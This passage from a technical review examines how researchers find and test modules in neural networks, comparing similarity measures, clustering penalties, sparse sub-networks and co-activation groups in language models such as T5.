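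The effect of dropout depended on the architecture. In the wider networks, it was much smaller relative to the effects of the penalties, and L1 began to raise $Q$ for the downstream measures, as predicted. But this happened only in a narrow range of L1 strengths, since slightly stronger penalties ruined accuracy. In the deeper networks, dropout's effect on the upstream measures was even larger relative to those of the penalties. Dropout raised upstream $Q$ most in the early layers and downstream $Q$ most in the later ones, so a single modularity score for the whole network would hide this difference.

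### How far the partitions agree

Two measures can give similar values of $Q$ but group the units quite differently. Lange and colleagues therefore compared the partitions directly, always within the same layer of the same network, so that any disagreement could come only from the choice of measure or from the imperfect search.

They used a score that Gates, Wood and colleagues introduced in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2019). For partitions without overlaps, it simplifies to

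$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{\max\left(|A_i|,|B_i|\right)}$$

where $A_i$ is the cluster that contains unit $i$ in one partition, $B_i$ is the cluster that contains it in the other, and $n$ is the number of units. The score is 1 for identical partitions.

On average, partitions agreed well when both came from upstream measures or both came from downstream measures, but agreed little when one came from each. Normalising usually made little difference. The same split between upstream and downstream measures appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

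Two measures can have a low agreement score without favouring different structures, because a graph can have several very different partitions with nearly the same $Q$. To check for this, Lange and colleagues also scored each measure's best partition on the other measure's graph and averaged the two values of $Q$. If the two partitions were alternative good solutions, each should still score well on the other measure's graph. This test broadly confirmed the split between the two families.

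Judging how close the agreement between the families is to chance is harder, because unrelated partitions don't score zero. In the four-unit example, the upstream and downstream partitions have an agreement of 0.5, although no pair of units is together in both. Two random halvings of a 64-unit layer would score about 0.51 on average, and two random divisions into four equal clusters about 0.29. The score also depends on the number of clusters. If one partition halves a layer and the other splits each half in two again, their score is only 0.5, even though the two partitions are consistent.

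Gates and colleagues designed the score to stay above zero for shuffled partitions, because the numbers and sizes of the clusters still match. They warn that correcting for chance requires choosing a random model, and that the choice is often ambiguous. Lange and colleagues used untrained networks as their baseline instead of shuffled partitions. This comparison shows how training changes the agreement, but not whether the remaining agreement between families is better than random. They also tried several other agreement scores and got similar results.

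The comparison with untrained networks also weakens the evidence for agreement within each family. Much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training, probably because the Hessian and output sensitivity are partly the same quantity. The networks use rectified linear units, so small changes in a layer's activations change the class scores linearly. The Hessian therefore consists of the same slopes $\partial y_o/\partial h_i$ as output sensitivity, except that it weights the outputs by the curvature of the loss.

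The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. They agreed little under weak regularisation of any kind, but very strongly as regularisation increased. Two upstream measures can therefore divide a lightly regularised network differently. Training also brought the upstream and downstream partitions slightly closer together. With a strong L1 penalty, these partitions agreed moderately, but only for the unnormalised downstream measures.

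### Which modules are "the" modules?

These results make it hard to talk about a network's modules without naming the similarity measure used to find them. Researchers need an upstream measure to learn what information a group of units carries, and a downstream one to predict what the network will lose without the group. For their activation partitions, Hod and colleagues grouped units by an upstream measure, but they lesioned the clusters to test a downstream effect. A low importance score for one of these clusters could therefore mean that its units share an input feature but contribute to different answers.

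Lange and colleagues connect the distinction to disentanglement and compositionality, two goals in research on how networks represent information. Researchers studying disentanglement look for units that separate the factors behind the input, such as an object's shape and colour, whereas compositionality concerns how a network combines parts to produce its output. Progress towards one goal may not bring progress towards the other.

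The study was limited to networks that classified handwritten digits, a task that may have no natural division into sub-tasks. Lange and colleagues think the two families could align better on more structured tasks or in larger models. The study also lacked known modules to compare the partitions with.

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment from the interpretability company Goodfire, did have known answers, but grouped pieces of weight matrices instead of units. One method grouped pieces that matter on the same inputs, and another grouped pieces with similar effects on the output. Mayner scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, an agreement score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance:

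| Test | Matter on the same inputs | Similar effects on the output | Combined measure (K-FAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small published networks | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| 27 artificial cases with planted groups | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

On the published networks, grouping by shared inputs recovered the known mechanisms almost perfectly, while grouping by effects did no better than chance. The ranking reversed on the artificial cases, but Mayner treats those as a diagnostic check because shared inputs contained no usable signal there. Grouping by shared inputs also isn't purely upstream, since whether a piece matters depends on its effect on the output. The experiment shows that a measure that works very well on one kind of network can fail completely on another, and it doesn't favour either family in general.

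### InnerSightNet uses both directions but does not compare them

InnerSightNet, a method by Lan and colleagues, produces a single partition using the signed mixture model, which groups units with similar links to the layers below and above.

In a convolutional layer, Lan and colleagues derive these links from the channels' outputs on $N$ images instead of from the weights. For channel $p$ in one layer and channel $q$ in the next, the strength is

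$$\delta(p,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{KL}_i(p^+,q^+)+\mathrm{KL}_i(p^-,q^-)}{\theta_i/|\theta_i|}$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of each channel's output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and $\theta_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two outputs. The denominator is therefore +1 or −1 and determines whether the link is activating or inhibiting. Lan and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a correlation, but KL divergence grows as the outputs become less alike. As printed, the formula gives the strongest links to channels whose outputs differ most, which makes the convolutional groups hard to interpret.

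In the four-unit example, every unit has a different combination of input and output, so the mixture model would not favor grouping by one over the other.

To choose the number of groups, Lan and colleagues combine three scores. The first is Lange and colleagues' input sensitivity, averaged over the pairs of units in a group. The second concerns "output representation", but this means the units' own activations and how consistent they are across images, not their effect on the network's answer. The third compares the connections that units share within groups and between them. None of the three measures downstream similarity in Lange and colleagues' sense. (The printed formula for the total also includes the first score twice and leaves out the second, presumably by mistake.)

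Lan and colleagues test what drives each group and what it affects only after forming the groups. To find what drives a group, they blank out a 5-by-5 patch of pixels at each position in the image and record how much the group's activations change. To find what it affects, they switch the group off. In the digit classifier, one first-layer group reacted most to patches at the lower right. Switching it off lowered accuracy most on the digit 5, followed by 6 (5.5%), 8 (3.4%) and 3 (2.8%). All four digits have a curve in that area, which would explain both results, but Lan and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing them.

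In the cat-and-dog classifier, too, groups seemed dispensable only when switched off one at a time. Lan and colleagues labelled the largest group in each of its three convolutional layers as either noise or not key to the task, partly because switching off any one of them hardly changed the accuracy of 98.7%. Switching off the third-layer group even raised accuracy to 98.8%, which they attribute to removing noise, but the test set had 1,000 images, so the gain amounts to one image. Switching off all three groups at once lowered accuracy to 93.6%.

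The remaining 70 of the 224 channels still classified most images correctly, and Lan and colleagues present this as a way to shrink networks. They compared it with channels selected by earlier methods:

| Method | Channels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InnerSightNet | 70 | 93.6% |
| Hod and colleagues | 81 | 93.5% |
| Filan and colleagues | 105 | 94.2% |

InnerSightNet kept the fewest channels, but it is hard to compare with Filan and colleagues' method, which produced a larger and more accurate network. A fairer test would compare the methods at the same number of channels and include a random selection of channels. InnerSightNet is also slow, taking about four hours for a fully connected network with 128 units in a layer and about seven for a convolutional one.

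InnerSightNet found 15 groups in a 64-unit layer of a digit classifier, whereas Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six. The networks weren't identical, but the gap is another reason to doubt that a digit classifier has one natural set of modules. Because InnerSightNet produces only one partition per layer, it can't show whether grouping units by inputs and by outputs would produce similar groups. Testing this requires grouping the units both ways and comparing the results, as Lange and colleagues did.

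*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* combines the two directions differently, by measuring how much of the information travelling from input to output passes through a given set of hidden units and through no others. For each digit, a step-by-step search looks for the smallest set that carries the relevant information, and switching off that set destroys the network's ability to recognise the digit. The set must both receive the information and pass it on, so units that respond to a digit without affecting the answer do not qualify. The method searches separately for each digit, so the sets, unlike the clusters in a partition, may overlap and need not cover the whole layer.

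## Whether separated connections bring separated functions

Few of the networks discussed so far had known modules to check a partition against. To address this, researchers can separate the connections through the wiring, the initial weights or a penalty during training, and then test whether the functions separate as well. They can also train a network on a task with known parts, as Watanabe and colleagues did with their three merged problems, and look for those parts in the connections.

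### Two sub-networks with few links between them

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a recurrent network from two sub-networks of 100 units each. Each unit connects to every unit in its own sub-network, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the sub-networks exist. Each sub-network receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network therefore has to recognise its own digit, but needs only one bit of information from the other sub-network, namely whether the other digit is odd or even.

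The modularity score of this division follows directly from $p$. With $N$ units on each side, a sub-network has $N^2$ internal links and sends $pN^2$ links to the other. The share of links that stay inside is $1/(1+p)$, and chance would put half of them inside, so

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| Share of possible cross-links present ($p$) | Links a unit receives from the other side | Share of all links that cross | $Q$ |
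|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 18% | 18 | 15% | 0.35 |
| 11% | 11 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 0.49 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Retraining.** They put a layer of only five units between each sub-network and its output, froze everything before the final weights, and retrained those weights to name one of the two digits. The narrow layer is necessary because a readout from all 100 units does very well even if the recurrent weights are random.
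- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best name one digit, and counted how many of these lie in each sub-network.
- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the states of a sub-network remained.

Each measure gives a sub-network one value for its own digit and one for its partner's. The specialisation score is the difference between the two values divided by their sum, so it is 1 for a sub-network that deals only with its own digit and 0 for one that deals equally with both.

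All three scores rose as the links between the sub-networks became fewer, but most of the rise came late. The retraining and correlation scores barely changed until $p$ fell below 1%, when a unit receives on average less than one link from the other sub-network and 100 from its own. The mask score rose from the start, but only slightly until $p$ fell below about 11%. At a $Q$ of 0.35, which is in the range Newman and Girvan gave for networks with strong communities, the sub-networks showed little or no specialisation.

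These thresholds require far more separation than the trained image classifiers had. Even in ResNet-50, about a third of the edge weight left its cluster. The comparison is rough because that share was calculated for 12 clusters and takes the strengths of weights into account, while $Q$ here only counts links.

Two sub-networks can score near zero even if they do different work. Each could recognise its own digit and then send the answer to the other. Both would then contain information about both digits, and the measures would count them as unspecialised. The task does not penalise a sub-network for holding information about the other's digit, so only the scarcity of connections between them keeps the information separate.

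In a later study, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, reduced the sub-networks to 25 units and replaced the mask measure with a lesion. They again found only weak specialisation at a $Q$ above 0.4. They then varied the conditions:

- If the two digits were often the same, specialisation disappeared, because knowing one digit already revealed much about the other. It became stronger when the two sides received letters from separate parts of the alphabet.
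- If each side saw only its own digit, the number of links between them mattered most. If both sides saw both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on size. It appeared when a sub-network became too small to recognise two digits by itself.
- A shared output layer led to more specialisation than separate outputs that competed to give the answer. With competing outputs, one sub-network often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, but their measures do not register it.

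Specialisation also changed between time steps. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, the sub-network that had not yet received its own digit began to specialise in the other one. A module's score can therefore depend on when the researcher measures it.

### Sub-tasks with their own weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) had used weight masks to study functional modules. They start with a known sub-task instead of a partition. They freeze the weights of a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight, so that the network still performs the sub-task with as few weights as possible. The overlap between two masks shows how much the two sub-tasks rely on the same weights.

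"Are Neural Nets Modular?" distinguishes specialisation, in which different functions use different weights, from reuse, in which the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. It reports a good deal of specialisation but little reuse. A network that learned to add and to multiply used largely different weights for the two operations. A network that added two separate pairs of numbers also used largely different weights for the two sums, although the same weights could have computed both. In a network trained to translate simple commands into actions, some weights served only particular combinations of words, which may help to explain why such networks often fail on new combinations.

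If a network doesn't reuse modules, it can contain several for the same sub-task, each handling different inputs. This violates one of the conditions behind Hod and colleagues' lesion tests, that only one group of units performs each sub-task. Masks also divide weights rather than units. Two sub-tasks can use separate weights that run through the same units, in which case no partition of the units can separate the sub-tasks.

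Learning a mask is a form of training, so it can create an ability rather than find one that was already there. Researchers have found masks that make random networks perform well. Béna and Goodman checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

Some image classifiers have separated connections by design. The designers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, split several of its layers into two halves so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that one half of the first layer contained mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. The same division appeared in a version trained on photographs of places. In Inception, whose layers consist of parallel branches, units for related features also tended to lie in the same branch.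 Separated connections can therefore lead to separated functions without anyone assigning them. However, these functions are kinds of visual feature, not self-contained sub-tasks, and Inception's branches also differ in filter size, which could favour different features in different branches.

### Penalising the n-cut and planting groups

Filan and colleagues tried to induce clusters in networks without such branches by adding the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the loss as a penalty, with a correction for rescaled weights. The sum of these eigenvalues sets a lower limit on the n-cut for $k$ clusters, for the same reason that the second eigenvalue set one for two clusters. The eigenvalues also change gradually with the weights, so ordinary training can reduce them.

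In one comparison, the penalty lowered the n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, which reduced the share of weight crossing between clusters from 59% to 46%. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the network made over 50% more errors.

Their other approach was to plant groups before training, by assigning units to groups at random and making the initial weights within groups stronger than those between groups. After training on the digits, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies. That gap of 3.45 is more than eleven times the gap for plain digit networks. Planting groups had little effect in convolutional networks.

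The n-cut cannot establish whether planted groups reflect learned structure. The groups existed before training, and shuffling destroys them whether or not training used them, so an untrained network with planted groups would also pass the shuffle test. At most, the result shows that training on the digits did not erase the groups. The groups may also have taken on separate functions, since AlexNet's split into halves was fixed in advance and the halves still learned different features. Testing this would require lesioning the planted groups and comparing the damage with that from lesioning equally large groups in a network that started without planted groups.

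### Training a layer to fall into clusters

Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters first and then train the network to respect them. Their measure applies to a single weight matrix, where $W_{ij}$ connects unit $i$ in one layer to unit $j$ in the next:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

$C$ is the share of the squared weight that stays inside clusters. It is 1 for complete separation and about $1/k$ for $k$ equal clusters chosen at random. Squaring makes strong weights count for more, so $C$ is not comparable with the n-cut. In the first layer of the six-unit network, two weights of 3 stay inside the clusters and two weights of 1 cross between them. The crossing weights make up a quarter of the absolute weight but a tenth of the squared weight, so $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9.

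Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the importance of separation. Because the units in a layer are interchangeable before training, the choice of clusters hardly matters. Golechha and colleagues simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units, usually four.

They first checked whether ordinary networks are already separated. They used a version of spectral clustering for single weight matrices, and found a $C$ of only about 0.6 for two clusters in a CIFAR-10 classifier, where chance gives 0.5. The results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar before training for separation and very different after it:

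| Clusters | Chance | Ordinary Pythia-70m | After two epochs of training for $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

They conclude that the clusters of ordinary networks are highly enmeshed. But two of the figures for the ordinary model are below chance, which is odd, since a search for good clusters should beat a random division even on random weights. The procedure as printed may explain this, because it clusters the units on the two sides of a matrix separately and includes no step for matching clusters across the two sides. If the pairing is arbitrary, $C$ will be close to chance however well separated the weights are. The conclusion is still plausible, because Filan and colleagues' n-cuts also show a large share of weight crossing between clusters.

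Golechha and colleagues easily separated the connections in several kinds of network: fully connected digit classifiers, small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained to add numbers modulo 113, and language models, including GPT2-small, fine-tuned on part of Wikipedia. The transformer solved the addition task completely with every component fully separated. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled that of an ordinary network, which suggests that both used the same algorithm. Separating the connections therefore need not change how a network solves its task, and the comparison does not show that the clusters do different jobs.

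They used two kinds of lesion to test what the clusters do. Switching off every cluster but one shows whether the remaining cluster is sufficient for recognising a class, and switching off only that cluster shows whether it is necessary. In the first version of the paper, they reported that clusters in the CIFAR-10 network specialised in particular classes. For example, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another for deer.

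*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a later version of the paper under a new title, no longer reports that separation increases specialisation. The original examples all came from the network trained for separation. With four clusters and ten classes, some cluster will matter most for trucks in any network, so identifying what the training added requires a comparison with an ordinary network divided into the same arbitrary blocks.

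The finding of smaller circuits remained after the revision. For each class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed weights that the network did not need, then counted those that remained. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, these circuits had 61% more weights on average when the network was trained without the separation term. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but their size may follow more or less directly from the training objective. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the weights in a matrix run between clusters, and the training pushes all of these towards zero. Comparison with a network trained to have equally many weak weights in arbitrary places would show whether the clusters themselves make any difference.

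Another reason the results for GPT2-small are ambiguous is that Golechha and colleagues explain their measure in two different ways. They left one of four clusters on at a time and gave each data point a count from one to four. The main text describes the count as the number of clusters required for a data point, which was one or two for most points in the separated model and three or four for many points in the ordinary one. An appendix describes it as the number of clusters that fail on the data point when they work alone. Under the appendix's definition, a count of one means that any of the other three clusters can handle the data point by itself, so those three would be interchangeable rather than specialised.

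They also argue on theoretical grounds that separated layers are simpler. The number of nearly independent directions that a layer can represent grows roughly like $e^n$ with the number of units $n$. If each direction has to stay inside one cluster, a layer of 64 units in four clusters can represent about $4e^{16}$ directions instead of $e^{64}$, so researchers have far fewer directions to search for features. However, the separation term does not enforce this. The next layer receives the activations of all four clusters together, so a feature could still be a pattern across several of them.

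### Clustered weights compared with competing modules

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested the clusterability loss on a harder task, classifying photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared it with ordinary training and with their own method, which leaves the weights unconstrained and makes groups of units compete.

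The method divides a layer of 512 units into modules, measures how strongly each module responds to an image, and passes on only the activations of the module with the strongest response. The loss has two additional terms. One encourages a single module to respond clearly more strongly than the others to each image. The other encourages the modules to be selected equally often across images, since otherwise the same module could be selected every time. Neither term uses the class labels.

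They measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module, which is zero if the two are independent and at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for four modules. They also switched off each module and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes that mostly activate it with the drop on all other classes. The table shows the results for the second of three fully connected layers, with accuracy drops in percentage points.

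| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The clustered network hardly differs from the ordinary one in class information, while the network with competing modules differs enormously, which agrees with Golechha and colleagues' revised conclusion. But the ranking changes when modules are switched off. Damage was most selective in the clustered network, and only slightly more selective for competing modules than for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. In the third layer, however, damage was most selective for the competing modules, with a difference of 18.2 points, compared with 13.9 for the clustered network and 6.8 for the ordinary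 one.

The class information measure favours Rossigneux and Haroun's method, because it depends only on which module is most active and they trained their modules to produce a clear and evenly distributed winner. A lesion instead tests what the rest of the network loses when a module is removed. The clustered network's lesion result is also weakened by how unevenly its modules share the classes. In the third layer, the division was about as uneven as if only 1.7 of the four modules had any classes, whereas the competing modules divided them almost equally. Still, the ordinary network's difference of 10.6 points is a warning that even when a layer is split into arbitrary quarters, with no attempt to make the network modular, the quarter most active for a class will usually matter more for that class.

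With competition, classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. In a further test, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all modules active during training and used the same two terms to shape the modules' responses. The modules again became associated with particular classes, but they worked poorly when only the winning module could pass on its activations. A module can thus be clearly associated with certain classes and still depend on the other modules to classify them.

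### Separate activity without separate weights

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti also chose the intended groups in their recurrent networks. They divided the hidden units into two halves and penalised information shared between them. One task was to remember two bits that brief pulses could each switch on or off. The other was to recover two chaotic signals from their sum.

For the signal task, Tomoda and colleagues tested whether a clustering algorithm could find the two halves without being given them. They built a similarity graph from the correlations between units, searched for the partition with the highest $Q$, and compared it with the intended groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement averaged 0.926 over 20 networks trained with the penalty and was 0.018 in networks trained without it.

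This shows that the algorithm finds groups that exist. The test was fairly easy, however, because the penalty reduced the dependence between the halves, which is exactly what the graph recorded. The network without the penalty also had to separate two signals, but the best partition of its units was unrelated to the two designated halves (0.018). That network may have divided the work between other groups, or not divided it at all.

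In the weight graph, the intended halves had a $Q$ of only 0.088, compared with 0.375 in the similarity graph. Tomoda and colleagues then removed the L2 penalty, which they had used throughout to keep the weights small:

| Signal task | $Q$, correlations | $Q$, weights | Separation of output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L2 penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Without L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

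Without the L2 penalty, the activity was just as separated, but the weights showed almost no sign of the separation. A search for structural modules in those networks would probably have missed a division that was clear in the similarity graph. One likely reason is that a network can have many weights between the halves whose effects are small or cancel out, and only a penalty on weights pushes training to remove them.

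Conversely, low shared information between two groups of units does not prove that they are two functional modules. All 20 networks learned the memory task, but ten of them developed no clear modules in their recurrent weights. Tomoda and colleagues describe these ten as cases in which functions separated without a matching change in structure. Yet in the one they examine closely, one half of the units stored both bits, while the other half had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise. Two groups share no information if one of them does nothing, so this network satisfied the penalty without dividing the task. Distinguishing a divided task from an idle group requires checking what each group contributes.

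### Counting modules with the eigenvalue gap

A stricter test requires a task whose parts are known and a network that nobody has divided in advance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports such a test on a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output is a different nonlinear function of one input, so an ideal network would consist of four separate channels.

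The paper's method looks for channels one layer at a time. It compares the incoming weights of every pair of units, ignoring the weights' signs and overall size, and joins each pair with an edge whose strength increases with their similarity. It then computes the eigenvalues of the Laplacian $I-D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ contains the sum of each unit's similarities.

In the ideal case, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of modules. Suppose the 32 units form four groups of eight, and each group receives only one of the four inputs. Units then have a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Each unit's row of $D^{-1}S$ contains 1/8 for the eight members of its group and 0 elsewhere, so each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and seven eigenvalues of 1 to the Laplacian. Together the groups give four zeros followed by 28 ones, and the wide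 gap after the fourth eigenvalue indicates four modules. If all units drew on all inputs equally, there would be only one zero, and the gap would come after it.

With ordinary training, the network learned the functions but mixed the four inputs throughout its layers, and no gap appeared after the fourth eigenvalue. The outputs can still be correct if later layers undo the mixing. For example, contributions from $x_2$ can cancel exactly in an output that should depend only on $x_1$.

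Noise can disrupt this cancellation, but only some kinds of noise led to modules. In the paper's experiments, each activation $h$ received random noise with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise is equally strong for all units, and its average effect is the same as that of an L2 penalty. Mixing the channels does not change the sum of the squared weights, so this penalty does not discourage mixing. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, the noise grows with the activation, and the gap appeared after the fourth eigenvalue. Stronger noise separated the channels further but made the predictions worse.

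The same effect is possible without noise. For one layer, the average extra error that the noise causes is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer. Adding this sum over all layers to the loss makes it costly for a unit to be active and to have strong outgoing weights at the same time. This penalty also produced four modules, while an L2 penalty produced none. The type of unit mattered as well. Modules were much weaker with tanh or sigmoid units, whose activations level off for large inputs, and a linear network trained with noise of $\alpha = 2$ did not form them at all.

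These results help explain two earlier ones. Filan and colleagues found that dropout made their networks more clustered but could not explain why. Switching off a unit at random changes its activation by $h$, so the variance of this disturbance grows with $h^2$, as it does for noise with $\alpha = 2$. The paper confirms that dropout also leads to modules on its task. This is compatible with Lange and colleagues' view that dropout produces near-copies, since the units within one of these channels all depend on the same input. The L2 penalty produced no modules here but made existing ones visible in Tomoda and colleagues' weights, so it seems to help only when something else has already separated the activity.

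In the most informative version of the test, the network had to combine the second and third inputs. When it had to combine them before applying the four functions, the eigenvalues showed three modules in the first hidden layer and four afterwards. When it had to combine the results at the end, there were four modules until the last set of weights, which mixed the two middle channels. The number of modules matched the structure of the task at each layer. A fixed number of clusters or a single score for the whole network could not have shown this.

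It is still a favourable case because each channel has its own input and output, so a researcher who finds the separated connections can immediately tell what each module does. An image classifier's pixels are not labelled by sub-task, and its sub-tasks may all use the same pixels.

The method also needs a lot of data. For a network to learn that an output does not depend on an input, its training set must include examples that lie close together and differ in that input. If covering one input densely enough takes $m$ examples, covering $D$ inputs takes on the order of $D\,m^D$. Experiments with different numbers of inputs confirmed that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With too little data, the penalty did not produce separate channels, even though the task had them.

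When the channels were instead wired separately from the start, the functions did separate. One network had two blocks, each receiving one input, followed by layers that combined their outputs. It learned a bell-shaped function of both inputs from examples in two of the four quadrants, and usually predicted the other two quadrants correctly. Each block had learned its part of the formula, the square of its input, up to a constant factor and offset. Fully connected networks fitted the training examples but failed in the new quadrants. In two or three of 20 runs, however, the network with separate blocks learned a different function that also fitted the examples.

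Even blocks separated by their wiring do not always compute their functions alone. In networks with four separate blocks followed by three fully connected layers, the shared layers did part of the computation when each block had a single layer. Blocks at least two layers deep computed the four functions almost entirely by themselves. Béna and Goodman's sub-networks also had separate inputs, but even a moderate number of links between them was enough for each to carry information about the other's digit. The four blocks had no such links, so information about one block's input could not reach another block before the shared layers.

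## Clusters in language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Nearly all are transformers, networks in which few units connect directly to each other, so researchers looking for clusters in them mostly build graphs from the units' activity or their effects on tasks instead of from weights.

### Why the weight graph is less useful here

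For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released openly, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both read the stream and add their output to it. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Leaving out biases, its output for a vector $x$ is

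$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $u_i$ holds the weights through which neuron $i$ reads the stream, and $v_i$ holds the weights through which it writes to it.

No single weight connects two feed-forward neurons in different layers. The later neuron reads the sum of everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, including the earlier neuron's contribution. The product $v_i\cdot u_j$ measures the direct path from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$, but it misses any influence that passes through the attention heads and neurons in between. Adding the stream's coordinates to the graph as nodes doesn't help much, because every neuron in every layer would then connect to the same 4,096 nodes. Golechha and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring separation within one weight matrix at a time.

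### Neurons that fire together

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) builds on the observation that few feed-forward neurons are active at once. In a fine-tuned version of T5-Large, a Google model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. If neurons that fire together could be grouped, a computer could skip most groups for any given input. Mixture-of-experts models work this way by design. Their feed-forward layers consist of separate blocks called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token.

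To find such groups in an ordinary model, Zhang and colleagues built a similarity graph for each feed-forward layer. To weight the edge between neurons $n$ and $m$, they took every input $x$ that activates both and summed the products of their activations, $h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$. A graph-partitioning algorithm then split each layer into groups of 32 neurons, which gave 128 groups per layer in T5-Large. They also trained a router to predict each group's total activation, so that the model could compute only the most active groups. Models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters kept over 95% of their performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters for each input.

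This doesn't yet show that the groups are meaningful, because random groups also did well. The table shows T5-Large's accuracy at determining whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers. The full model scored 89.5%, and the versions in the table used 20% of the neurons.

| How neurons were grouped | Groups chosen by true activations | Groups chosen by trained router | Groups chosen by one random member |
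|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.3% | 84.1% | 36.3% |
| By similar incoming weights | 88.8% | 87.5% | 36.4% |
| By co-activation | 89.1% | 87.5% | 68.5% |

With a trained router, random groups lower accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points, so most of the surviving performance comes from having few neurons active. The last column is better evidence for the groups. In that test, the model chose which groups to compute using only the incoming weights of one randomly chosen neuron from each group. Accuracy was 68.5% for the co-activation groups and close to guessing for the other two kinds. One neuron's incoming weights can therefore be used to predict fairly well when the rest of its co-activation group will be active, but not what the group does.

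In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried to assign functions to such groups. They used the MoEfication method to divide T5 into 16 groups per layer, and also studied Switch Transformer, a similar model trained with 16 experts per layer from the start. They wrote 576 yes-or-no problems: 529 on telling apart two senses of a word, 39 on recognising true facts, and eight taken from standard language tasks.

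They scored each neuron on each problem by how well its highest activation in a text predicted the answer, and selected the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer. They counted a group as functional for one kind of problem if it contained more of these neurons than expected from random placement (p < 0.001).

| Share of groups that count as functional | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
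| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of T5's random groups passed the test for word senses, although the p-value suggests that almost none should. The p-value is calculated as if the problems were independent, but the same neurons are often good at many of them. Comparing the real groups with random ones is therefore more informative, and the real groups do better on all three kinds of problem. In T5, part of this advantage comes from the method, which groups neurons that fire together. These neurons have similar activations, so if one predicts an answer well, the others in its group probably do too.

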